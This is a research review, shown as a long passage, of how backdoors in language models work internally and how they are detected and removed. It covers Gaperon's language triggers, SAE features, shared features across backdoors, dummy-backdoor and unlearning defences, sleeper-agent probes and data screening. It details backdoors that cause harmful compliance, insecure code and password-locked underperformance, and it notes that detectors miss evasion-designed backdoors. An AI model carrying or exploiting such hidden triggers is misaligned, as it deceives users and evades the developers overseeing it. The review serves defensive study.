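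The two studies also disagree about which late components matter. Kulumba attributes most of the effect to the final MLP and no notable effect to attention in layers 27 and 30. Lasnier's team patched only attention heads when ranking components, and used a different score and corruption, so the results are hard to compare directly. Both studies found something in layer 17, where Lasnier's maps show a head active for both triggers.

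### Features that detect and features that control

A single position in the 8B model's residual stream is a list of 4,096 numbers that holds the trigger signal and much else. In September, Antoun and colleagues tried to separate its contents with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites an activation $x$ as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{j} h_j\, d_j$$

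Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and $h_j$ is its strength. Training pushes most strengths to zero so that only a few features are active at a time, which is meant to make each feature correspond to something recognisable.

The team asked two things about these features. One was whether any of them detects the trigger. They compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 samples of ordinary training text. The translations are there because a feature that is active whenever French is coming would otherwise look like a trigger detector. They scored each feature by

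$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of a feature's activations that fall on triggered prompts, and the recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts that activate it. A perfect detector scores 1.

The team also tested whether a feature controls the behaviour. They set the strengths of up to ten candidate features to zero and counted how often triggered prompts still led to French or German. They also steered the model by adding a feature's direction to the activations on 100 English prompts without the trigger, and counted how often the model changed language.

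The table gives results from layer 15 of the 8B model, with one SAE in each row. "Steered" is the share of untriggered prompts that switched language under the best steering. The last two columns give the share of triggered prompts that switched before and after the team removed the candidate features, both with the SAE in place.

| Trigger | Where the SAE was trained | Best detector ($F_1$) | Steered | Before removal | After removal |
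|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| French | MLP output | 1.000 | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| German | Attention output | 1.000 | 0% | 93% | 96% |
| German | MLP output | 1.000 | 0% | 94% | 90% |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

Every SAE in the table contains a feature that detects its trigger almost perfectly. Removing such features from the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer 15 has almost no effect on the payload, which depends on the signal the residual stream has already accumulated from earlier layers. This fits the second of Kulumba's three phases.

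In the smallest model, weak detection can accompany strong control. In its layer 12, the best German detector scored only 0.25, yet removing the candidate features lowered the rate of German by up to 86 points. In layer 8, steering produced French on 98% of prompts, but removing features lowered the triggered rate by at most 5 points. These are the best results from several SAEs at each layer, and the detection and control figures may come from different SAEs. Even so, they give reason not to rely on detection scores when choosing what to edit.

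At the top of the 8B model, Antoun's team found a different kind of feature, which they think reflects a language the model has already selected. The best French feature in layer 31 was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on such prompts. Steering with the candidate features produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing them left the backdoor working.

The strong results in the residual stream call for some caution because they come from SAEs whose training text contained the trigger about fifty times as often as the ordinary mixture. Only someone who knows the trigger can prepare such text. With the ordinary mixture, removal lowered the French rate at this layer by at most 38 points and the German rate by 2. Of the four SAEs the team trained on the enriched text at this site, two distorted the activations so much that the French backdoor stopped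 working before the team removed anything. A third allowed removal but hardly any steering. A different kind of SAE detected the triggers equally well but gave almost no control over French.

These features, which respond to the trigger, could suppress German but not induce it. Antoun and colleagues think this is because German made up less than 1% of the pretraining text, but their own results suggest that this isn't the whole reason. At the same layer, a feature from an SAE trained on data without the trigger steered the same model into German on 93% of prompts. The best detector in the two residual-stream rows is also the same feature for both triggers, so it can't by itself determine which language follows.

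### Evidence from other models

Gaperon is the most closely studied case, but researchers had already examined attention in backdoored models. Much of that work used BERT, an older transformer that processes a whole text at once and that people fine-tune to classify text. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) poisoned models that judge whether a review is positive. When the trigger was present, heads that normally attended to words of praise or blame, or to punctuation, attended to the trigger instead. On IMDB film reviews, 86% of backdoored models showed this shift in heads that normally focus on separators, compared with 1% of clean models.

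*Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) looked for attention heads in which most tokens gave their largest share of attention to the trigger, and found them in 90 of 95 backdoored models and none of 94 clean ones. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that several heads in a backdoored model also show nearly identical attention patterns when the input contains the trigger.

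Attention heads that focus on a trigger can contribute to a backdoor while something else sustains much of its effect. Lyu and colleagues removed every head whose attention had moved to the trigger, and accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 22 to 32 points, depending on the dataset. The attacks had succeeded at least 97% of the time before the removal, so the models still misjudged roughly two thirds or more of triggered reviews. The removed heads were mostly in the last three of twelve layers, whereas Gaperon assembles its trigger in early layers. This may be because a classifier has less to assemble when its trigger is one word, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell.

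In models that generate text, the importance of single components varies a good deal. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that early MLPs mattered most in a model with 355 million weights. Replacing the output of one of them with its average cut the attack success rate from 29% to between 13% and 19%. In much smaller toy models, the same treatment of a single MLP removed the backdoor completely. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) made single heads in critical layers spread their attention evenly, and the attack success rate fell by 38 to 60%. In Gaperon, no gathering head accounts for more than about 3%, but the difference could come from how the heads were tested. *Backdoor Collapse* disabled heads in a working backdoor, while Kulumba's team restored them one at a time in a broken one. If a backdoor needs many heads together, disabling one would have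 a large effect and restoring one would have a small effect.

*SafeSeek* (2026) describes a method by Yu and colleagues (2025) that ranks attention heads by how much the payload depends on them, then combines the important ones into a single vector. Adding this vector to the activations strengthens the backdoor, and subtracting it suppresses the backdoor.

Another approach is to compare a poisoned model with a clean one. According to Lasnier and colleagues, Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) did this with a model of 3 billion weights and found changes in attention in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that the comparison mixes the trigger's circuitry with everything else that the poisoned training changed. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to make such changes easier to read. They train an SAE on the model before fine-tuning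 and then fine-tune the SAE too, so they can follow how each feature changes. They describe the work as preliminary.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models so that a trigger phrase made them agree with a user's wrong answer. By comparing the weights in their early layers with those of clean fine-tuned models, Khilar could often identify one of the trigger's tokens. Resetting all of those weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so the weights that revealed the trigger most clearly were not the ones that ran the backdoor. The same was true of Antoun's features. In a 32-layer model, no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were, which suggests that the early layers detect the trigger with a lot of redundancy.

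### Is there a separable detector?

There is good evidence that Gaperon, a single network, processes its French trigger in stages, as the three-network system does. The model assembles the trigger early, carries the result at one position, and converts it into French output at the end. This evidence comes from activation patching, which tests causes, so it is stronger than the evidence from Gu's team, who inferred from averaged activations that some neurons in their traffic-sign network were dedicated to the backdoor.

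The shared language heads also fit this picture. Because Gaperon can already write French, its backdoor only has to detect the trigger and pass the result to the parts of the model that produce French, without a separate network to supply the attacker's answers. Sharing in the late layers would therefore be expected, and it is compatible with an early signal specific to the trigger. The overlap is also only partial, since four to seven of the ten trigger heads are not among the top language heads.

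Whether someone could also remove the detector and leave the rest intact depends on what they try to remove. The signal seems fairly separable. When Antoun's team removed the right features, the model continued triggered prompts in French only 3% of the time and in English 89% of the time. Similarly, Karayalçin's team disabled backdoors in vision transformers by removing one direction. But Antoun's team checked which language the model wrote, not how well it wrote or what else it had lost, and inserting the SAE had already weakened the backdoor.

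There is much less reason to think that the parts that compute the signal are separable from the rest of the model. Many heads in several layers each do a little of the gathering, and the model also uses the final MLP for ordinary French. Nobody has yet disabled the early heads and measured the effect on text without a trigger. If the model performed worse on that text, it would mean that the model also uses those heads for other purposes, so a defender could block the signal but couldn't remove the parts that compute it without harming the model.

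The evidence for all of this is limited. The three Gaperon studies share authors and use the same finished models, so nobody knows how much the results would change if someone retrained the models. Kulumba and colleagues analyzed the German trigger internally, but their curves were too noisy to interpret, although the trigger works 98.3% of the time in the model they studied. Antoun and colleagues couldn't train reliable sparse autoencoders for the 24B model.

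The payload also limits how far the findings generalise, because switching language redirects an ability that the model uses all the time. Lasnier's team leaves open whether a harmful backdoor would reuse existing circuits in the same way or need its own. Safety training normally suppresses some harmful behaviour that a model is capable of, so a trigger might only have to lift that suppression. A payload such as the exact command in Zhang's agents is something new that the model has to store. The trigger may matter just as much, because a subtler one, such as a style or a topic, has no fixed set of tokens for early heads to assemble, so the first phase may look quite different.

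## Whether different backdoors share internal parts

A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can find the direction that carries its signal and remove that direction, as Karayalçin's team did in vision transformers. But a defender who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. If many backdoors used the same part of a network, the defender could find that part by planting a backdoor of their own, then disable the part to stop all of them. In 2026 several teams looked for such a shared part, and three of them used what they found to develop removal methods.

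### Two places where backdoors could meet

The Gaperon circuit has an early stage that assembles the trigger and a late stage that produces French. Other backdoors could share parts of either stage or anything in between.

Different backdoors might have separate trigger detectors that all feed one shared signal, which means roughly "behave differently now" whatever the payload is. Blocking that signal would then stop those backdoors even if the defender knew neither the triggers nor the payloads.

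Two backdoors might instead share only the parts that produce the same payload. Any trigger that makes a chat model comply with harmful requests has to overcome the model's tendency to refuse them, so two such backdoors would look alike late in the network even if the parts that detect their triggers had nothing in common. A defender could use this similarity too, but would first have to guess what the attacker wanted.

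Comparing backdoors that have the same payload can't easily tell these possibilities apart. Comparing backdoors with different payloads is more informative.

### Five features in Qwen3-8B

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, made that second comparison. They gave the same triggered prompts to a backdoored model and to the clean model it came from, then passed the residual-stream activations of both through a ready-made SAE. For each SAE feature $i$ they calculated the average shift over $N$ prompts:

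$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(p_j) - z_i^{\text{clean}}(p_j)\Big]$$

Here $z_i(p_j)$ is the strength of the feature on prompt $p_j$. Both models received the same text, so any shift must come from the difference in their weights. For each backdoor, the team kept the ten features with the largest shifts. They called a feature shared if it was in the top ten for at least two backdoors.

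Ten sparse autoencoder features were selected in Qwen3-8B for each of three backdoors. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it answer with a fixed sentence, and one was a password lock, which kept the model from being useful unless the prompt contained the password. Five features appeared in more than one of the three sets. If the sets had been drawn at random from the autoencoder's roughly 65,000 features, any two would share a feature only about once in 200 tries.

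Chance is a weak baseline, though, and the comparison doesn't separate the backdoor from everything else that fine-tuning changed, the same objection that Lasnier's team raised to earlier work. Two of the three backdoors used the same collection of instructions for training, and the team searched for their features on the same set of maths problems. A model fine-tuned on the clean examples alone would have been a better comparison. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in fine-tuned models, some of them backdoored, with the same neurons before fine-tuning, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. If so, different fine-tuning runs might use the same features whether or not the training data contained a trigger.

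### Suppressing and amplifying them

Mahmoud's team then used steering to suppress each feature on triggered prompts and amplify it on clean ones. The table shows the results for four backdoors that the team had not used to choose the features. The first number in each cell is the percentage by which suppression cut ASR, and the second is the percentage of clean prompts on which amplification produced the payload.

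| Held-out backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 | 68 / 5 | 30 / 3 |
| Gives unsafe advice for one country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 | 8 / 14 | 65 / 29 |
| Misjudges sentiment (fine-tuned) | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 | 4 / 91 | 0 / 65 |
| Misjudges sentiment (edited weights) | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 | 7 / 26 | 3 / 11 |

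The results look more like several controls with overlapping effects than a single common switch, which would appear in the table as a column of high numbers. F33881 comes closest to that pattern. Suppressing it cut the ASR by 96% for the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, but by only 44% for the refusal backdoor and 8% for the fixed sentence, which had been used to help select F33881. Suppressing F25828 completely stopped the refusals but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor.

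The amplification figures for sentiment are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model chooses between two labels and any change that makes it choose the attacker's label counts as a success. In the same study, amplifying a generic direction built without any trigger produced the wrong label on 100% of clean prompts for both sentiment backdoors, yet suppressing that direction lowered their attack success rates by less than 4%.

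The password lock behaved differently because its trigger restores normal behaviour. Suppressing the features had no effect on it, but amplifying four of the five made the model answer without the password at least 83% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the features relate to switching between modes of behaviour rather than to harm itself.

Steering results are hard to interpret even when the effects are large. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two vectors that each steer towards one task can also steer towards an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt built those vectors to behave this way, whereas Mahmoud's features came from an SAE trained without reference to the payloads. Still, a direction can control two backdoors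 without being a part that both normally use.

### Where the features don't transfer

The team planted the backdoor in the last row of the table by editing weights directly. No feature cut its ASR by more than 42%, and Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that it overlaps only partly with the others. Its payload was the same kind of sentiment error as in the row above, so how a backdoor is planted seems to affect which parts it uses.

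In what the team calls an inductive backdoor, the training examples linked a certain year to one country's food, and the model generalised to favouring that country in answers to unrelated questions whenever the prompt contained that year. The five shared features neither responded strongly to this backdoor nor reliably suppressed the bias. Two other features, both specific to that country and its language, did control it. This backdoor came from training data alone, so the shared features' failure can't be attributed to edited weights.

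### A classifier and a training method

If the shared features mark triggered prompts in general, a classifier trained on one backdoor should also detect others. Mahmoud's team trained a classifier on the ten most shifted features of the harmful-compliance backdoor and tested it on the other backdoors. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt gets a higher score than a random clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.78 for Qwen3-8B, 0.81 for a 12-billion-weight Gemma model, and 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B.

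These averages somewhat overstate the method's performance. They include the harmful-compliance backdoor itself, and without it the figure for Qwen3-8B drops to 0.76. They also leave out the backdoor in edited weights, where the score was 0.52. For each model, the reported average matches the better of two types of classifier. The team writes that it trained only on one backdoor, but an appendix describes classifiers trained on features from each backdoored model, which would be an easier test than transfer. Even with a score of 0.8, a monitor that checks every prompt would raise many false alarms if triggers are rare.

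The study's removal method, Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), suppresses the directions of the shared features during fine-tuning, so that the model can't easily lower its loss by using them. The defender doesn't need the trigger or the poisoned examples, but has to control the fine-tuning and obtain suitable features from other backdoors.

On Qwen3-8B, CAFT lowered the attack success rate compared with ordinary fine-tuning from 95% to 3% for harmful compliance, 100% to 0% for the fixed sentence, 89% to 2% for unsafe advice and 100% to 9% for sentiment. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, perhaps because a model needs to be able to refuse for legitimate reasons. On a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, CAFT lowered the rate for unsafe advice only from 32% to 29%.

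The team checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Scores under CAFT were close to those under ordinary fine-tuning. But the two larger Qwen models scored about 25% under both treatments, which is what guessing would give on four-option questions, so their scores can't show whether CAFT preserved the models' abilities. The published comparison doesn't include Qwen3-8B, the model with the clearest reductions in ASR.

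### Trigger-activated change

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, asked a narrower question, whether backdoors with the same payload affect a model in similar ways. They used chat models in which a trigger led to compliance with harmful requests. For a prompt $x$ and the same prompt with trigger $t$ applied, written $g(x,t)$, the trigger-activated change (TAC) at layer $\ell$ is the average difference in activations:

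$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[h_\ell\big(g(x,t)\big) - h_\ell(x)\Big]$$

The team planted two backdoors in each model. Each trigger was an inserted string, a literary style, or a sentence structure. They read the activations at the last token before the model starts its answer, averaged them over 50 prompts, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two changes in activations.

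In the lower layers, the similarity varied with the types of trigger. From the middle layers onwards, it was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different types. The similarity across types is more striking because a style and an inserted string have almost nothing in common as text.

### Similar payloads, similar activations

The main alternative explanation is that the activations resemble each other because the model is about to do the same thing in both cases, whatever detected the trigger. A simple model shows how far this could go. Suppose the change for each trigger is the sum of two parts:

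$$\text{TAC}(t) = u_t + v$$

Here $u_t$ comes from detecting that particular trigger and $v$ from preparing the payload. Let the detectors be completely unrelated, so that $u_1$, $u_2$ and $v$ are all at right angles. If both $u$ parts have length $a$ and $v$ has length $b$, then

$$\cos\big(\text{TAC}(t_1),\text{TAC}(t_2)\big) = \frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

If two backdoors have nothing in common before the payload, their similarity is 0.8 when the payload part is twice as long as the detection part, and 0.6 when it is about 1.2 times as long. Such backdoors could therefore reach all the similarities that Iwahana's team found across types. Their similarity would also rise with depth, as the measured similarity did, because later layers are closer to the answer.

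The payload was the same throughout, so it doesn't explain why triggers of the same type were more alike. Either their detectors overlap, or the triggers change the text in similar ways. Two archaic styles, for instance, would probably shift activations in similar directions even in a model without a backdoor. Measuring those shifts would show how much of the similarity comes from the text.

Iwahana and colleagues recognised the problem and ran two checks on a model with two inserted strings as triggers. The two triggers led to clearly different answers on only 4 of 99 prompts. On those four, the changes were still very similar in the middle and later layers. But in the example they print, one answer describes a harmful script in prose and the other begins to write it as code. Both answers comply with the request, so the payload hasn't really changed.

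The other check is more convincing. The team also got the model to comply with an adversarial suffix, a string that a search program finds without changing the model's weights. On 16 prompts, all three methods produced answers with nearly the same meaning. The two backdoors' changes resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix's change, so the two triggers share something beyond compliance itself. It may be a route that fine-tuning created. A shared route would be unsurprising, because the team planted both backdoors in a single training run. The suffix also adds a lot of unusual text, which would lower its similarity to anything else. The team treats the first check only as supporting evidence, because it rests on so few prompts.

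### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

A defender may be able to use this similarity without knowing its cause. Iwahana's team planted a second backdoor, the dummy, with a trigger it chose and the same payload as the unknown backdoor. It then trained the model to refuse harmful requests that contained the dummy trigger. The team hoped that undoing the dummy would also disrupt whatever the unknown backdoor relied on.

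A developer can mix the dummy examples into the original fine-tuning data, and someone who downloads a finished model can plant the dummy afterwards. Both stages used 200 examples with the dummy trigger, and the first also included refusals of ordinary harmful requests to keep the model from becoming generally compliant. For a downloaded model, the procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics card.

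The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the unknown trigger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the team treated as a downloaded model. A response counts as a successful attack if it contains none of the usual refusal phrases. The last column is from a separate run in which the team trained the backdoored model only to refuse ordinary harmful requests.

| Unknown trigger | Before | Dummy planted | Dummy removed | Refusal training only |
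|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted string | 84% | 81% | 1% | 58% |
| Literary style | 93% | 92% | 7% | 88% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 80% | 2% | 24% |

The results for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B were at least as good, with final ASRs of 3% or less. The method also worked on a model with three unknown backdoors and on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights. By comparison, pruning half of the fine-tuned weights left the ASR for Llama above 70% for every trigger. Another language model scored the quality of ordinary answers from 0 to 10. The scores rose slightly for Llama and fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 for Mistral.

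Refusal training alone did much worse, so the dummy trigger evidently matters. It is less certain that planting the backdoor matters. The last stage trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain something odd, and this behavior might generalize to other oddities even if the backdoors share no mechanism. Training on the same refusals without first planting the dummy backdoor would have tested this, but the team doesn't report such a run.

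Some of the transfer may also come from a trigger detector that responds to more than the exact trigger, like the one that accepted Gaperon's trigger words in the wrong order. In Llama with the inserted-string backdoor, the dummy trigger led to compliance 33% of the time before anyone had planted it, compared with 5% without a trigger. The dummy looks nothing like the original trigger, so the model had apparently learned to respond to strange strings in general.

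The ASRs for styles may be too high. In one test, the team used a second literary style as the dummy. Even before they planted it, requests rewritten in that style got past refusal 72% to 86% of the time in all nine downloaded models, including those whose backdoor had nothing to do with style. A small model did the rewriting, and it may have garbled many of the requests so badly that nothing recognisably harmful was left to refuse. This could also explain part of the 93% in the table.

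The defender must know what kind of payload the attacker planted. Iwahana and colleagues tested a wrong guess by planting a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, while the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the dummy cut the unknown backdoor's attack success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but left it at 84% in Mistral. With the right guess, the method also removed insult backdoors and restored a model's ability to solve arithmetic problems that a trigger had made it get wrong. These results are consistent with the backdoors sharing payload machinery rather than a general switch. When the payload is unknown, the team suggests planting several dummies for different tasks, which takes more computing time and may reduce quality.

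### Unlearning one backdoor of eight

Another June 2026 study, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues), found some transfer between different payloads. The team put eight backdoors into each of several Llama and Qwen models by continuing their pretraining on partly poisoned text. The payloads came in pairs: French or German, positive or negative sentiment, one of two fixed sentences, and all capitals or all lower case. The team then trained each model to ignore just one trigger, by showing it that trigger followed by the normal continuation of the text, and measured the effect on the other seven backdoors.

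In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the two that changed capitalisation also suppressed the French one. Most of these effects ran in both directions. Training on clean text without triggers left all eight backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result. On standard benchmarks, the models that had undergone unlearning scored within about two points of those trained on clean text.

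The fixed sentences were the exception in every model. Unlearning other backdoors left their average ASR close to 100%. Unlearning one of the two fixed sentences didn't suppress both equally, but it did weaken some of the other backdoors. Bouger's team thinks that fixed sentences may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. They're also the only payloads that ignore the preceding text. The other six continue it in a different language, tone or typeface, so a model that relearns how to continue a text normally might lose them more easily.

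All eight triggers consisted of three uncommon words, and Bouger and colleagues warn that the models may simply have learned to ignore triggers of that form. That can't fully explain the results, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had the same kind of trigger and survived. In a small test where one trigger was a row of emoji, unlearning the emoji backdoor weakened the French one, but unlearning the French one had little effect on the emoji one. This test is limited evidence because transfer between the two had been weak to begin with.

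The team also looked for an internal explanation. Let $\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'}$ be the average distance that unlearning backdoor $b'$ moves the activations of component $\ell$, measured on texts that contain the trigger for $b$. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) compares this with the movement from unlearning $b$ itself:

$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell}\Big|\,\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'} - \bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}\,\Big|$$

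A small CASD means that the two kinds of training changed the components by similar amounts. Smaller CASDs were associated with a lower ASR for $b$, with a rank correlation of around 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The ASR typically stayed high until the CASD fell below a certain value, then dropped sharply.

The correlation is impressive, but it may only reflect that unlearning worked, without explaining why. Once a model has stopped responding to the trigger for $b$, however this happened, its activations on texts with that trigger ought to resemble those of any other model that has stopped responding to it. The distance should therefore shrink whenever the ASR does. This is another case of the payload problem, since the behaviour the models share is producing no payload. It would be better evidence of a cause if the distance early in unlearning predicted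 which backdoors would later disappear.

The experiment closest to a real defence used the Gaperon models, which already had their language backdoors from pretraining. Bouger's team added the other six later. In the 8B model, unlearning the lower-case backdoor reduced the ASR of the older French and German ones. A defender could therefore sometimes weaken a backdoor from pretraining by planting and unlearning a new one with a different payload. The choice of new backdoor matters, as Iwahana's failed transfer from insults to harmful compliance shows, but it is hard to predict which one would work against an unknown old backdoor.

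Neither team tested its method against an attacker who expects it. Both acknowledge that an attacker might try to make a backdoor that changes activations differently from the defender's. The benchmark in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. The paper reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models, but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

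### Probes built without a trigger

Researchers hoped to find a common signal even before these studies. In 2024 Anthropic researchers reported, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, that they could detect when the models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave, without using any information about the trigger or payload. They gave a model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted the activations for the harmless answer from those for the incriminating one to get a direction, then measured how far the activations on ordinary prompts pointed in that direction.

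A probe built from a single question reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt indicated a certain year. The probe found nothing in the original model, which had no backdoor. In the backdoored model, the probe responded when the trigger appeared with a coding question, but hardly at all when the trigger appeared with other questions, on which the model behaved well. The probe was therefore detecting that the model was about to write insecure code, not just that the trigger was present.

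The question did not matter very much. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The researchers found that the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger the payload dominated the activations in the middle layers, which allowed many directions to detect it. They warned that this might be an artefact of how they had planted the backdoors. When Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe with 50 questions for their own backdoored models, its average AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67, which suggests that the warning was justified.

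In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use such a probe to switch backdoors off. They had in mind people who download modified open models from strangers and can't tell what else the modification changed. They built a direction from six of Anthropic's questions and steered 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion weights along it. This worked no better than steering along random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a real user wouldn't have the trigger.

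This is consistent with the 2024 result, which was about detection. A direction can show that a payload is coming without controlling it, as some of the SAE features in Gaperon did. Mahmoud's figures also support this distinction. Suppressing the rebuilt probe direction cut the ASR by 38% to 44% for the two backdoors with harmful answers, and by 15% or less for the others.

*Ghost Hunt* is evidence against the simplest version of a shared switch, one that a few general questions about honesty and danger would reveal. It didn't test Mahmoud's SAE features or the dummy backdoor, both of which start from a backdoor the defender knows. Its random-direction control would also have helped in Mahmoud's steering experiments. The published baselines for those experiments are two other meaningful directions, so they don't show how much steering in a random direction at the same strength would have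 lowered the ASR.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right option when it can no longer write a decent paragraph. CAFT and the unlearning experiments change weights instead of steering, so the damage may differ, but both teams relied on multiple-choice tests to show their models still worked. Of the three removal studies, only the one by Iwahana and colleagues scored written answers, and those scores showed the loss of quality in Mistral.

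## Screening the training data

Poisoned examples have to be in the dataset when training starts, so a defender who holds the dataset can search it for them. Unlike the dummy-backdoor defence, this doesn't require guessing the payload. If the search succeeds, the defender deletes the examples and trains a new model, which never learns the backdoor. The best-known methods first train a network on the suspect data, then use its activations to find the examples that planted the backdoor.

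### Spectral signatures

Suppose an attacker adds pictures of planes to the training data, each bearing the trigger and labelled "bird". The "bird" class then contains two groups, which the network has to recognise by different features. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that because the trigger is a strong clue to the label, training amplifies it and so pushes the two groups' activations apart.

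Their method takes one class at a time. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations of a late layer for the $i$-th of the $n$ examples in the class, and $\hat R$ the average of all $n$. The defender subtracts $\hat R$ from each example's activations and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The top singular vector $v$ of that matrix is the direction along which the examples vary most. Each example's score is its squared projection on that direction:

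$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender sets an upper limit on how many poisoned examples the class might contain, discards 1.5 times that many examples, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrains the network from scratch on the rest.

This works only if $v$ points towards the poison. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class and $\Delta$ the difference between the average activations of clean and poisoned examples. The poison adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ along the line between the two averages, and this has to stand out from the natural variation. Tran and his co-authors prove that a cut-off on the score puts less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each group on the wrong side if

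$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the most that either group varies in any direction. With 5% poison, the averages must be about $11\sigma$ apart, and with 0.1%, about $77\sigma$. The method can succeed without meeting this condition, but the formula shows why a little poison in a large class is harder to find.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In nine of the 16 main tests, the method removed every poisoned picture. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250, yet the retrained network gave the attacker's label to only 2.0% of pictures containing the trigger. A network trained on clean data did so for 1.2%. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 92% and 93%.

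The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the procedure deletes pictures from all ten. Guarding against 250 poisoned pictures means deleting 3,750, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Losing that many does little harm with CIFAR-10, but it might do more with a dataset that has many rare but legitimate examples, since those can also lie far from the average.

### Activation clustering

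*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of activations but looks for two groups instead of one direction. The method compresses the last hidden layer's activations to ten numbers per example. The k-means algorithm then splits each class into two clusters by assigning every example to the nearer of two centres.

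K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender still has to test them. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without a suspect cluster and have it classify the examples left out. The retrained network mostly assigns clean examples to their given label and mislabelled ones to the class they came from. The defender divides the number assigned to their given label by the number assigned to the most common other class, and treats a result below 1 as a sign of poison. In the experiments, this ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The test relies on wrong labels. The retrained network would probably classify a correctly labelled bird with a trigger in the corner as a bird, so the test would miss it.

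Two other tests take less computation. One compares the clusters' sizes, and the other measures how well the clusters separate. They work when one cluster is small and distinct. Poisoned examples usually formed such a cluster, while clean classes split more evenly. Neither test worked well on a class of warning signs with 30% poison. The class split 29 to 71, about as unevenly as some clean classes, and its separation score was 0.09 with or without the poison.

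With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. Chen's team also removed the backdoor by correcting the labels on the poisoned digits and training the network on them for 14 more passes, whereas training a new network took 80 passes through the full dataset. But in all these tests, at least a tenth of the target class was poisoned.

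### When the poison doesn't stand apart

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both depend on poisoned examples producing different activations inside the network from clean ones, and researchers have since designed attacks that make the two similar. Hidden-trigger poisoning is an early example. Saha and colleagues tested the spectral method against it on 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and made detection easier by specifying which category to search. The method flagged 135 pictures for each pair of categories, but for most pairs none of those pictures were poisoned.

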